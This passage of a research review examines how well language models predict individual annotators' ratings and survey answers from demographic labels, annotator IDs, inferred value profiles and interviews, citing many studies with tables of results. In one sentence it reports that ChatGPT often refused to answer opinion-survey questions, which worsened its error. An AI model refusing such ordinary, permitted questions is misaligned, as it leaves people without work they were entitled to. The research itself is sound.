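Asking models to reason about how the annotator's group might react to the text made the predicted shifts more accurate. But for particular combinations of text and group, the improvement over chance was below 0.04. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often made estimates worse, because models began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

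Wang and colleagues' estimates for individuals agree with Hu and Collier's low figures. In POPQUORN, no single demographic attribute explains more than 2.6% of the variation in how people rate the same text.

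## Training a model on annotators' demographics

Training a model on how real members of a group rated texts might correct any wrong assumptions it has about that group. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics: Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They combined five earlier datasets into DEMO, which Occhipinti and colleagues later used. It contains 147,297 ratings that 2,614 annotators gave to 21,632 texts.

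| What people rated | Texts | Annotators | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

All the annotators were from the US. The five datasets have only age, gender, race and education in common, so the profiles contained those four labels and nothing about politics.

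The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B on these ratings and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that scores each rating option. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's four labels, an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds, because chance differences between runs can be as large as a small real effect.

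The score was macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for each rating option, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common rating.

### Familiar annotators and new ones

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in two ways. The instance split tests the model on new texts. For offensiveness, for example, the model trained on 1,050 comments and was tested on 300 others, with all 262 annotators appearing in both sets. In the annotator split, the model trained on ratings from 183 annotators and predicted how 53 others rated comments it had already seen in training.

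For annotators seen in training, demographic labels gave a small but consistent improvement over text alone. Annotator IDs gave a much larger one, and adding labels to the IDs made no substantial difference. For new annotators, labels and IDs both added almost nothing, but the IDs could not have helped because the model had never seen them. The paper presents these scores as charts, without exact values.

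The researchers repeated two of the tasks with Mistral 7B and found the same pattern for familiar annotators. A third model, Qwen2.5, gave unstable results, so the evidence comes mainly from one model family.

Training improved on prompting. When the researchers prompted an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B without further training, labels mostly made no difference or slightly hurt performance, except on politeness, where they raised F1 by about three points. But training on text alone also beat prompting on most tasks, so much of the benefit came from learning the task.

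The failure with new annotators has at least two possible causes. The labels may contain little information about these ratings, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues' low figures for POPQUORN suggest. Also, 183 people may be too few to learn from, especially if the effect of age may depend on gender or education. A much larger pool of annotators might reveal weak patterns that this experiment missed.

IDs also improved predictions of how people's ratings were distributed. On texts that divided people, the combined predictions for each text's annotators came closer to the real distribution when the model had IDs. On texts that people agreed about, IDs made little difference. So a model can avoid treating a group as uniform if it learns how individual members rate, though here it could do so only for people in its training data.

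### Labels that work as names

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that labels helped with familiar annotators but not with new ones because the model was using combinations of labels to recognise people. They compared annotators whose combination was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. On offensiveness, 17 people shared the most common combination, which was a white woman in her fifties with a college degree. Labels produced the largest gains for annotators with unique combinations and no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones.

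In a small invented example of this, five people rate mildly rude comments from 1 to 5, and each person gives every comment the same rating. Four are women with identical labels, and Erik is the only man. A model given only the text predicts the overall average, and a model also given the labels predicts the average for each combination of labels.

| Annotator | Labels | Real rating | Text only | With labels | With ID |
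|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman, 50–59, college | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Beth | Woman, 50–59, college | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Carol | Woman, 50–59, college | 4 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Dora | Woman, 50–59, college | 4 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Erik | Man, 25–29, high school | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Average error | | | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0 |

Labels reduce the average error from 1.12 to 0.80, but this is weak evidence that demographics matter because the whole improvement comes from Erik. The four women's errors average exactly 1 point with or without labels. If Frank, a new annotator, has Erik's labels and rates these comments 4, the model with labels will predict 1 and be 3 points off, while the model with only the text will be 1.4 points off.

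In datasets of this size, many annotators have a combination of labels that no one else shares. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports 177 combinations among the 262 offensiveness annotators, using occupation as well as the four labels, so at least 92 of those annotators had a combination to themselves.

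Another possible explanation for the gains is that people with rare combinations of labels may have had unusual experiences that affect how they rate. In that case, the labels would be informative. Testing this would require several people with the same rare combination, some in the training data and some held back. Either way, the gains don't currently help predict new people's ratings, because the model can't apply what it learned from Erik to Frank.

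An earlier experiment in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* controlled for this kind of false gain. It trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on toxicity ratings from 5,002 annotators, with a separate output layer for each annotator. The researchers then added a layer shared by all annotators in the same demographic group. In the control, they kept this layer but shuffled annotators between groups, so the groups no longer reflected demographics.

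| Annotators | F1 without groups | F1 with real groups | F1 with shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Without the shuffled groups for comparison, the one-point gain for the youngest annotators might have looked like evidence that demographics helped slightly. The experiment used one attribute at a time, and most groups were far too large for that attribute to identify anyone.

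### Past ratings in place of an ID

An annotator's ID is useful only if the model has trained on that person's ratings. A description of a person's values, or a few of their past ratings in the prompt, might work for someone the model hasn't trained on. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used past ratings with a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and were the overall winners of the contest described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). The contest asked entrants to predict each annotator's rating in one task and the distribution of ratings for each text in the other. Sorensen and Choi won both tasks by predicting individual ratings and then combining the predictions.

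They also measured the effect of removing information from the prompt. The table shows errors in predicting individuals on the two larger datasets, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and many past ratings | 0.289 | 0.156 |
| Many past ratings | 0.295 | 0.156 |
| Demographics and one past rating | 0.305 | 0.185 |
| No model: always the most common rating | 0.316 | 0.239 |

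Removing demographics made no difference on sarcasm. On irony, it increased the error by 0.006, which was statistically significant but less than half the increase from cutting the past ratings to one. In a third dataset, about paraphrases, the prompt also contained the annotator's ID, yet cutting the past ratings to one raised the error from 0.119 to 0.216. The past ratings evidently gave the model information that it hadn't learned to associate with the ID, though this dataset had only four annotators.

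All the annotators in the irony and sarcasm tests were also in the training data. The method could take a new person's ratings without retraining, but these results don't show how well that would work.

### When demographics did better than IDs

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found almost the opposite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. Giving the model the annotators' demographics reduced its error, while giving it their IDs increased it. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, had trained a different kind of model on the same dataset. The table gives both models' average error, in points on the toxicity scale.

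| Information besides the text | Fleisig and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ID | 0.92 | – |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | – |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | – |

The two studies found very similar results for demographics but different results for IDs. Adding IDs reduced Gordon and colleagues' error by 0.20, so the dataset must contain a lot of information about individuals that Fleisig and colleagues' model didn't use. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model handles descriptions in words better than arbitrary numbers. Gordon and colleagues' model instead learned a separate embedding for each annotator.

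That can't be the whole explanation, because Orlikowski and colleagues also wrote IDs into the text, and the IDs worked well. But they used Llama 3 8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as the RoBERTa model. They also had more data on each person, since the offensiveness annotators in DEMO supplied about 50 ratings each, compared with about 20 here.

The profiles in Fleisig and colleagues' study could also have identified individual annotators. The dataset had no annotator IDs, so the researchers assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets matched more than one annotator, so some of the drop to 0.69 may come from the model identifying individuals.

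The study also tested one profile item at a time, a rare direct comparison between labels and attitudes. The annotator's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem gave the lowest error of any single item, 0.87, followed by race at 0.88. Neither improved much on text alone. Gender gave an error of 1.0, clearly worse than text alone, even though a model could ignore a useless label. Some of these differences may therefore come from how well each training run went, which makes the gain of 0.09 from demographics less certain.

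Gordon and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with the later work. Demographics helped when the model had no other information about the annotator, and adding individual information helped much more. They did not test IDs alone, so their experiment can't show whether demographics add anything once a model has the annotator's ID. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tested that on the same dataset and found no significant gain.

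Xu and colleagues make the best recent case for demographics. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and chooses two or three of them for each rating, partly according to the annotator's demographics. It predicted toxicity ratings with lower error than every competing model for every demographic group. It also did best for most groups on ratings of offensiveness and of how doctors talk to patients. A fine-tuned Llama with demographics in its input did worse on these datasets, so the way a model receives the labels may matter.

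However, this model also learns an embedding for each annotator, and in four of the five datasets most annotators appeared in both the training and test data (an overlap of 85% to 92%). In the doctor–patient data, the 589 annotators had 478 different combinations of labels, so the labels could easily have identified individuals. The toxicity result is harder to explain this way, because the reported overlap was only 40%. A separate score for annotators who were not in the training data would show whether demographics helped with them.

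Xu and colleagues also had a language model invent ratings for demographic personas and added them to the training data. This helped on offensiveness and safety. But randomly chosen personas helped more than ones selected to represent different demographic profiles and rating habits, so the benefit may have come from having more data.

### Training on the answers of whole groups

Demographic labels have done much better when the target is a group's distribution of answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four models on 3,229 Pew Research Center questions and the answers of 22 US groups. Each training example paired a question and a group with the share of the group that chose each option. The training minimised a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

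loss = Σ (real share) × log (real share / predicted share)

The sum runs over the answer options, and the loss is zero when the predicted shares are exactly right. If a group splits 60–40 on a question and the model predicts 90–10, the loss is 0.31. Predicting the group's majority answer with near certainty gives an even higher loss, so the training discourages flattening.

Training reduced the earth mover's distance between predicted and real answers on OpinionQA, whose polls were not in the training data, from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. Treating every option as equally likely gives 0.178, only slightly worse than Llama 2 7B before training. Two samples of real people differ by about 0.031, which is roughly the best a model could do.

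Training also improved predictions for age groups, although none of the 22 groups in training was an age group. It closed about 45% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original error on age groups and the best possible score, nearly as much as for the groups in training. To test whether the labels mattered, Suh and colleagues named the wrong education group in the prompt. Predictions got worse as the named group's education moved further from the real group's, just as real groups' answers differed more when their education levels were further apart. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

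This need not conflict with the failure to predict new annotators. In the carbon-tax example, a model that knew each age group's split exactly would still be wrong about 40% of individuals. Averaging over a group removes the individual differences that make its members hard to predict from a shared label. Suh and colleagues' groups also included political parties and ideologies, which predict survey answers far better than age or education predicts ratings of a rude comment.

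Even at group level, much of the gain can come from learning how people in general answer. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on answers from 46 countries in the World Values Survey. They then replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The table shows the similarity between predicted and real answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a scale where 1 means identical.

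| Model and prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Before training, right country | 0.613 |
| After training, random country | 0.786 |
| After training, right country | 0.823 |

About 82% of the improvement remained when the prompt named a random country, with a range of 47% to 90% across the seven models. These figures probably understate how much the models learned about people in general, because naming the wrong country can make a model's predictions worse than naming none.

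*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) likewise attributes most of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning to matching the answers in the training data. It recommends using those answers as a baseline and crediting a trained model only if it comes closer to the real distribution than its training data does.

Cao and colleagues' models did worse on new questions than on new countries. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had not been trained on any African countries, scored 0.881 for them on familiar questions and 0.783 on new ones. Even after training, the models' answers varied less between countries than people's answers do.

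## Predicting people from descriptions of their values

A description of a person's values can help a model predict the answers of someone it hasn't trained on, which an annotator's ID can't do. How well this works depends on where the description comes from and how closely it relates to the question.

### Writing a profile from past ratings

Sorensen and colleagues make the most direct comparison of labels, descriptions of values and raw past ratings. They use an encoder model that writes a profile and a decoder model that predicts ratings from it.

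1. The researchers divide each person's ratings at random into two parts. The first part can contain as few as two ratings or as many as all but two.
2. The encoder reads the first part and lists values or beliefs that might explain it. Its instructions ask for general beliefs and allow speculation. The best encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no extra training for the task.
3. The decoder, a base version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reads the profile and an item from the second part. It learns to give a probability to each possible rating.
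4. After training on half of the people, the decoder predicts the ratings of the other half.

The researchers then trained separate decoders that received demographic labels, raw past ratings or no information about the person. They tested the decoders only on people who were not in the training data, so the decoders could not use labels to recognise individuals. Labels had helped with this in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment.

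### Measuring what a profile adds

The comparison uses the decoder's loss, which is low when it gave a high probability to the rating the person chose:

loss = −ln(probability given to the person's actual rating)

usable information = average loss without information about the person − average loss with it

One question in the data is whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. The decoder assigned a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile mentioned a strong belief in individual liberty, and a 94% probability to "immoral" when the profile described putting the collective good above individual needs.

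Suppose the decoder would give each of the three answers a probability of one third without a profile. With a profile saying that the person values liberty, it gives "moral" a probability of 0.92. If the person does answer "moral", the profile reduces the loss from −ln(1/3) = 1.10 to −ln(0.92) = 0.08, a gain of 1.02 nats.

Suppose the question is whether an employer may require its staff to be vaccinated. A belief in liberty could support either the worker who refuses or the employer who wants to set the terms of the job. A good decoder would barely change its probabilities, so the gain would be close to zero. A decoder that treated the belief as clear support for the worker might give the person's actual answer a probability of only 4%. The loss would then be 3.22 nats, 2.12 worse than with no profile.

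Sorensen and colleagues tested whether profiles change predictions in ways that make sense. For each item, they took the two profiles out of 100 that produced the most different predictions and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the decoder responds to what the profiles mean, but the test used only the most extreme pairs. Most profiles will narrow the prediction much less than the one in the vaccine example does.

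### Labels, inferred values and raw ratings

The table covers the three large datasets that include demographic labels. It gives accuracy on new people, with usable information in brackets.

| Information about the person | US opinion survey | Hate speech | Toxicity of chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| All labels | 61.0% (0.128) | 70.7% (0.003) | 71.6% (0.002) |
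| Inferred value profile | 60.3% (0.117) | 74.8% (0.060) | 75.7% (0.074) |
| Labels and inferred value profile | 62.4% (0.158) | 75.0% (0.059) | 75.4% (0.070) |
| Up to 32 past ratings (16 for chatbot conversations) | 62.3% (0.158) | 76.3% (0.079) | 77.0% (0.105) |

On the hate speech and chatbot conversation datasets, demographic labels barely helped prediction, while value profiles raised accuracy by about four points. The profiles kept 71% to 76% of the information in the ratings. A profile helped prediction about as much as eight raw ratings on the opinion survey, and as much as four to eight on the other two datasets. Even the raw ratings reduced the loss by only 14% to 16%, so any one person's answer remained hard to predict.

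Labels did slightly better than inferred values on the opinion survey because they included party and ideology. The researchers also separately tested "identity" labels, presumably things like sex, race, education and income, and "value" labels, presumably party, ideology and religion. Age was not available. Identity labels raised accuracy from 52.0% to 53.3%, and value labels to 60.1%. Ideology alone gave 59.2%.

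These figures suggest that politics produces most of the gain, at least on a survey with many political questions. Hwang and colleagues' experiment on the same family of polls could not separate demographics from politics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) still mixes the two, since the example persona for its "Demographic" baseline is a strong Democrat and a liberal.

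### Inferred values are not stated values

In these experiments, the encoder inferred people's values from their ratings; people did not state their values themselves. The results therefore show that a short text can hold much of the information in past ratings, but they do not show that asking people about their values would work as well.

An inferred profile needs a history of ratings, which a new user doesn't have. It may also predict well for the wrong reason, since someone who rarely calls comments toxic may believe in free speech or have read so many insults that they no longer notice them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that people may not want a system to expose their values. They leave to future work whether people feel the profiles represent them.

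The hate-speech annotators also answered questions about their attitudes, such as how important religion is to them and whether toxic comments are a problem, which allows a small comparison with the inferred profile. Their answers on religion improved predictions by 0.010 nats and their answers on toxic comments by 0.001, while the inferred profile improved them by 0.060.

Survey answers added very little for new annotators. This supports the suspicion that the answers had helped Fleisig and colleagues' model partly by identifying individuals.

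Single survey questions are still a weak test of value statements. In a fair test, researchers would ask people to describe their own values and compare the results with profiles inferred from the same people's ratings. Jia and colleagues noted in 2026 that persona studies had not established which kinds of personal history help predict a person's held-out answers.

### Survey answers as value statements

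Answers to a survey about values come closer to what people would say about themselves. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Liwei Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) rewrote 253 questions from the World Values Survey as first-person statements. For example, a respondent who chose "very secure" when asked how secure they feel gets the statement "I feel very secure these days". The dataset covers about 93,000 people, with an average of 242 such statements each and 31 statements about demographics.

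The collection mixes values in the ordinary sense with opinions and circumstances, such as whether the person's family has gone without food and whether the person worries about losing a job.

For each of 800 people, models read up to 200 statements and predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three sets of target questions. In the coarse version, "agree strongly" and "agree" count as the same answer, and in the fine version they are separate.

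| Method | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Majority answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, before training | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, after training | 74.7% | 60.6% |

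Liwei Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics cannot replace a precise description of someone's values. GPT-4o's results support this only partly. It scored three points higher with value statements than with demographics in the coarse version, but five points lower in the fine one. With only 50 statements, it scored 60.6% in the coarse version, about the same as with demographics. The demographics included country, religion and the language spoken at home, which probably matter much more in a survey of over 70 countries than in a survey of one.

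GPT-4o also did worse in every condition than a rule that predicts the world's most common answer for everyone. The rule has an advantage because it uses other respondents' answers, which GPT-4o was not given.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on the answers of up to 1,600 people per question raised its score by about 20 points in each version. The trained model slightly outperformed a search through all of the roughly 92,000 training respondents for the people most like the target. When the search was limited to 1,600 people, it scored 70.4% in the coarse version, about four points below the trained model. So the model had learned how answers relate to one another, using far fewer people than the full search.

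The researchers also trained Llama on the two kinds of profile separately, with the same number of examples. The model trained and tested on statements scored 73.5%, and the one for demographics scored 67.4%. Choosing the most common answer scored 65.0%, so demographics added about 2.5 points and statements added 8.5. This is the study's best evidence that statements predict people's answers better than demographics do, though it compares 200 statements with only 31 demographic facts.

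Training on one kind of profile did not carry over to the other. The model trained on demographics scored 63.8% when given value statements, worse than always guessing the most common answer. A model trained on an equal mix scored 73.7% with statements and about 68% with demographics, so training on both did not hurt performance on either.

### Ten basic values and the opinions they predict

A profile of 200 survey answers is long, and many of the answers are about particular issues. Psychologists have tried to describe people with far fewer, more general values. The best-known scheme, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten values.

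| Value | What matters to the person |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
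| Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values indirectly. Respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who looks for adventures, and rate how similar they are to each person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The ratings give a score for each value.

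In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores predict opinions. They used the scores of 54,763 people in the European Social Survey to sort them into 100 clusters with similar values. These clusters and 28 countries made up 128 target groups, each represented by its average scores. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each group.

The training uses arguments that other researchers labelled with the values they express. If an argument expresses tradition and security, and the group scores at least 3 on both, the model learns to present the argument as something it would say. If either score is below 3, the model learns to present the argument as something it would not say. A second exercise uses the group's scores to teach the model to rate how much each value is "like me".

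The fine-tuned models then answered 123 other questions from the survey, on trust, well-being, politics and democracy. Their mean squared error was 0.099, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The original LLaMA had an error of 0.137 when its prompt gave the scores and defined each value, and ChatGPT had an error of 0.169, partly because it often refused to answer. But ChatGPT did better than the fine-tuned models on politics, with an error of 0.106 against 0.139.

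An error of 0.099 is large for a group. Its square root is 0.31, or about three points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the target is the group's average answer, always guessing the middle of the scale would give a smaller error on any question where that average is between 0.19 and 0.81. Kang and colleagues do not report this baseline or compare values with demographics. For the 28 countries, an obvious alternative would have been to give only the country's name.

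The study also predicts groups rather than individuals, because the researchers had no suitable data on individuals' values. Suchecki and Florès's regression gives a rough idea of how well general values predict individuals' attitudes. Their value items explained about 7% of the variation, so general values help but leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

### Attitudes closer to the task

Someone's attitude to women's rights should predict how they rate sexist comments better than their score on "tradition" does. Aiqi Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues tested attitudes of this kind in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024). They asked 43 people in the UK to judge 1,600 social media posts, with up to 23 judgements per post. The annotators also completed three short questionnaires measuring authoritarianism, acceptance of hierarchy between social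 groups (social dominance), and hostility to feminist demands (hostile neosexism).

A regression compared high scorers on each questionnaire with moderate scorers. High authoritarianism multiplied the odds of calling a post sexist by about 14. High social dominance and high neosexism each cut the odds by about 80%. Being a man multiplied the odds by about three, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

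The evidence is too weak to conclude that attitudes matter and demographics don't. Gender, the only demographic in the regression, had a corrected p-value of 0.073, compared with 0.039 for each of the three attitudes. That difference is small in a study of 43 people. The effect of authoritarianism was also much smaller, and not significant, among people with very high scores, which is hard to explain if the attitude itself caused the effect. Agreement between annotators was close to zero, so some may have answered carelessly.

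Earlier work that the study cites strengthens its case for attitudes. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators with racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The study found a similar pattern with a different prejudice, and in both cases the attitude is about the subject of the text.

Aiqi Jiang and colleagues also put annotator descriptions into prompts, but each description combined demographics with attitudes, so the results don't separate their effects. The results also varied widely. A short description raised the F1 score of Flan-T5, a small Google model, from 60.9 to 64.7, but lowered the score of a fine-tuned Llama 3 from 50.3 to 43.4.

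### When the profile nearly contains the answer

If a model infers someone's values from their answers to a survey and then predicts more answers from the same survey, the inferred values may only restate the earlier answers. Some of the profiles in Sorensen and colleagues' study appear to do this. They instructed the encoder to describe general beliefs, but the profiles of opinion-survey respondents include items such as "Supports free tuition for public colleges". The test excluded questions whose answers the encoder had seen, but it could include closely related ones.

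When the researchers sorted everyone in the chatbot toxicity data into two groups, each with one shared profile, they kept 60% of the usable information. One profile described high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity. A person's past rate of calling things toxic might predict their future rate equally well, without any mention of values, but the study has no such baseline. On hate speech, though, two groups kept none of the information and eight kept 46%, so a simple division into strict and lenient raters cannot fully explain that result.

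Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on the subject of the statements. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about religion when it received statements about only one subject.

| Statements in the profile | Accuracy on religious questions |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| 3 on economics | 32.7% |
| 20 on ethics | 64.3% |
| 9 on religion | 75.9% |
| 200 on all subjects | 72.8% |

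Nine statements about religion did better than 200 on all topics, so a large part of the benefit comes from statements closely related to the question. But statements about ethics also raised accuracy by 27 points, and repetition is a less likely explanation for that gain. Ma and Powell's experiment with dissimilar statements gave a similar result. On economic questions, 200 statements barely changed accuracy, which went from 58.3% to 58.0%. The survey has only six economic questions, so the profile contained almost no statements closely related to them.

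The behaviour test by Kang and colleagues is circular in a more basic way. They gave models everyday scenarios that each fit or conflict with one value, and asked whether the models would act as described. The correct result was set by the group's value score, so if a group scored 70% of the maximum on benevolence, a model did best by making the benevolent choice 70% of the time. The test used no real person's behaviour and shows only whether a model acts in line with its assigned scores. The fine-tuned models barely improved on the original LLaMA, with an error of 0.071 against 0.073.

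### Statements too vague to help

A value statement can also fail because it would fit almost anyone. One of the weaker profiles in the chatbot data describes a person who values open-mindedness, believes in kindness and dislikes hostility. Few people would disagree with any of that, and it doesn't help predict which rude remarks this person would consider toxic. Gemini's profiles are usually more specific, but they also contain filler such as "Possible political bias" and "Inconsistency in application of criteria".

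A poor profile can be worse than none. On the chatbot conversations, profiles written by the two smaller Gemma encoders reduced usable information by 0.015 and 0.038 nats, while Gemini's profiles increased it by 0.074 nats. All three encoders had read the same kind of ratings, so the difference came from the profiles they wrote.

Saying how strongly a person holds a view does not necessarily make a statement more useful. Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared statements that included the strength of a view, such as "strongly agree", with ones that gave only its direction. They describe the first kind as more informative, but GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with both (63.6% and 63.5%). Longer descriptions don't necessarily help either. When Aiqi Jiang and colleagues gave Flan-T5 every question and answer from the annotator's questionnaires instead of a short summary, its F1 score fell from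 64.7 to 59.0, which was lower than its score with no description of the annotator.

### When people choose against their stated values

People may say they want short, factual answers from a chatbot and then prefer long, friendly ones. If this is common, a profile of stated values would predict their choices badly even if they described their values specifically and honestly.

The only relevant data here come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which about 1,400 people chose between chatbot replies. The participants also answered questions about what they wanted from language models. Sorensen and colleagues tried to predict which of two replies each person chose.

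| Information about the person | Accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | – |
| Stated preferences | 58.4% | 0.004 |
| Self-description | 58.9% | 0.006 |
| Inferred value profile | 60.4% | 0.020 |
| Up to 8 past choices | 58.0% | 0.009 |

With an average of six choices per person, the data are too noisy to show whether people follow their stated preferences. Inferred values appear to predict choices better than stated ones, but the differences are about as large as the margins of error, and the inferred profiles appear to contain more than twice as much information as the choices they came from. A variable that seems to record only the order in which the questionnaire listed the preferences improved predictions by 0.013 nats, more than the preferences themselves did.

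A mismatch alone would not show which profile is wrong. Someone who asks for short answers but keeps choosing long ones may not know their own taste, or may regret the habit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people see and edit their inferred profile, so that it contains values they endorse on reflection. An edited profile might predict some of their choices less well, because they could remove accurate but unwelcome descriptions.

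## Interviews, questionnaires and the limits of longer profiles

A two-hour interview contains far more information than a list of demographic labels or a short statement of someone's values. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, then gave a model each transcript as a profile.

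The AI interviewer followed a script that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, a series of in-depth interviews with people across the US. The script begins with the person's life story and then covers subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. On average, the AI added 82 follow-up questions and participants spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

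### Scoring a model against the person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the model got right) / (share of answers the person repeated two weeks later)

In the first version of the study, the model matched 68.85% of survey answers when it had the interview, and participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The normalised accuracy was therefore 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85, which is the model's accuracy relative to participants' own consistency, not the share of answers it got right.

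On the 150 questions that the latest version scores, random guessing matches 35.2% of people's answers and people match 79.5% of their own, so guessing would score 0.44 rather than zero.

A score can also exceed 1. Suppose someone is torn about a question and has an 80% chance of saying yes each time they are asked. They will repeat their earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts yes for this person will be right 80% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. A model that scores close to 1 can therefore still miss some answers that it could have predicted.

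### What the interview added

Later versions of the paper changed the questions, added profiles made of survey answers, and eventually replaced the model. The first two columns of figures give normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, and the third gives the plain share of correct answers.

| Profile | First version (2024), GPT-4o | Revised version, GPT-4o | November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 |
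|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, including politics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 60.4% |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.70 | 0.71 | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | – | 0.82 | 69.3% |
| Interview | 0.85 | 0.83 | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | – | 0.86 | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 1 | 1 | 79.5% |

The first version scored 177 survey questions, some of which nearly repeated the interview. For example, both the survey and the interview asked whether the person was born in the US. The researchers later checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 survey questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy with interviews is 72.4% when those questions are included and 69.4% when they are not, so the overlap added about three percentage points.

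A stronger model did not make up for the information that labels leave out. When Park and colleagues scored both models in the same way, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points with both interviews and labels, so interviews stayed roughly nine points ahead.

That lead is over a profile that the study calls "demographic" but that includes the person's ideology and party as well as their race, gender and age. As in Hwang and colleagues' survey experiment, no condition leaves politics out, so the results can't show how well age, race and gender would do alone.

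Much of the interview added little accuracy. In exploratory tests with GPT-4o, the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, and normalised accuracy fell only from 0.83 to 0.79, still well above the 0.74 for labels. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 0.81, so the facts mattered more than the person's way of talking. Combining interviews with survey answers also added only about three points.

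Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They had designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Answers already in the transcript

The interview can help in two ways that have little to do with values. The person may have already given the answer while talking about something else, or mentioned a fact that implies it. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly doesn't have a supervisor at work.

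Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' transcripts and classify each person's survey answers as stated in the transcript, implied or neither. On average, 10.5% of a participant's answers were stated, and 41.4% were either stated or implied.

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-description | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
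| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

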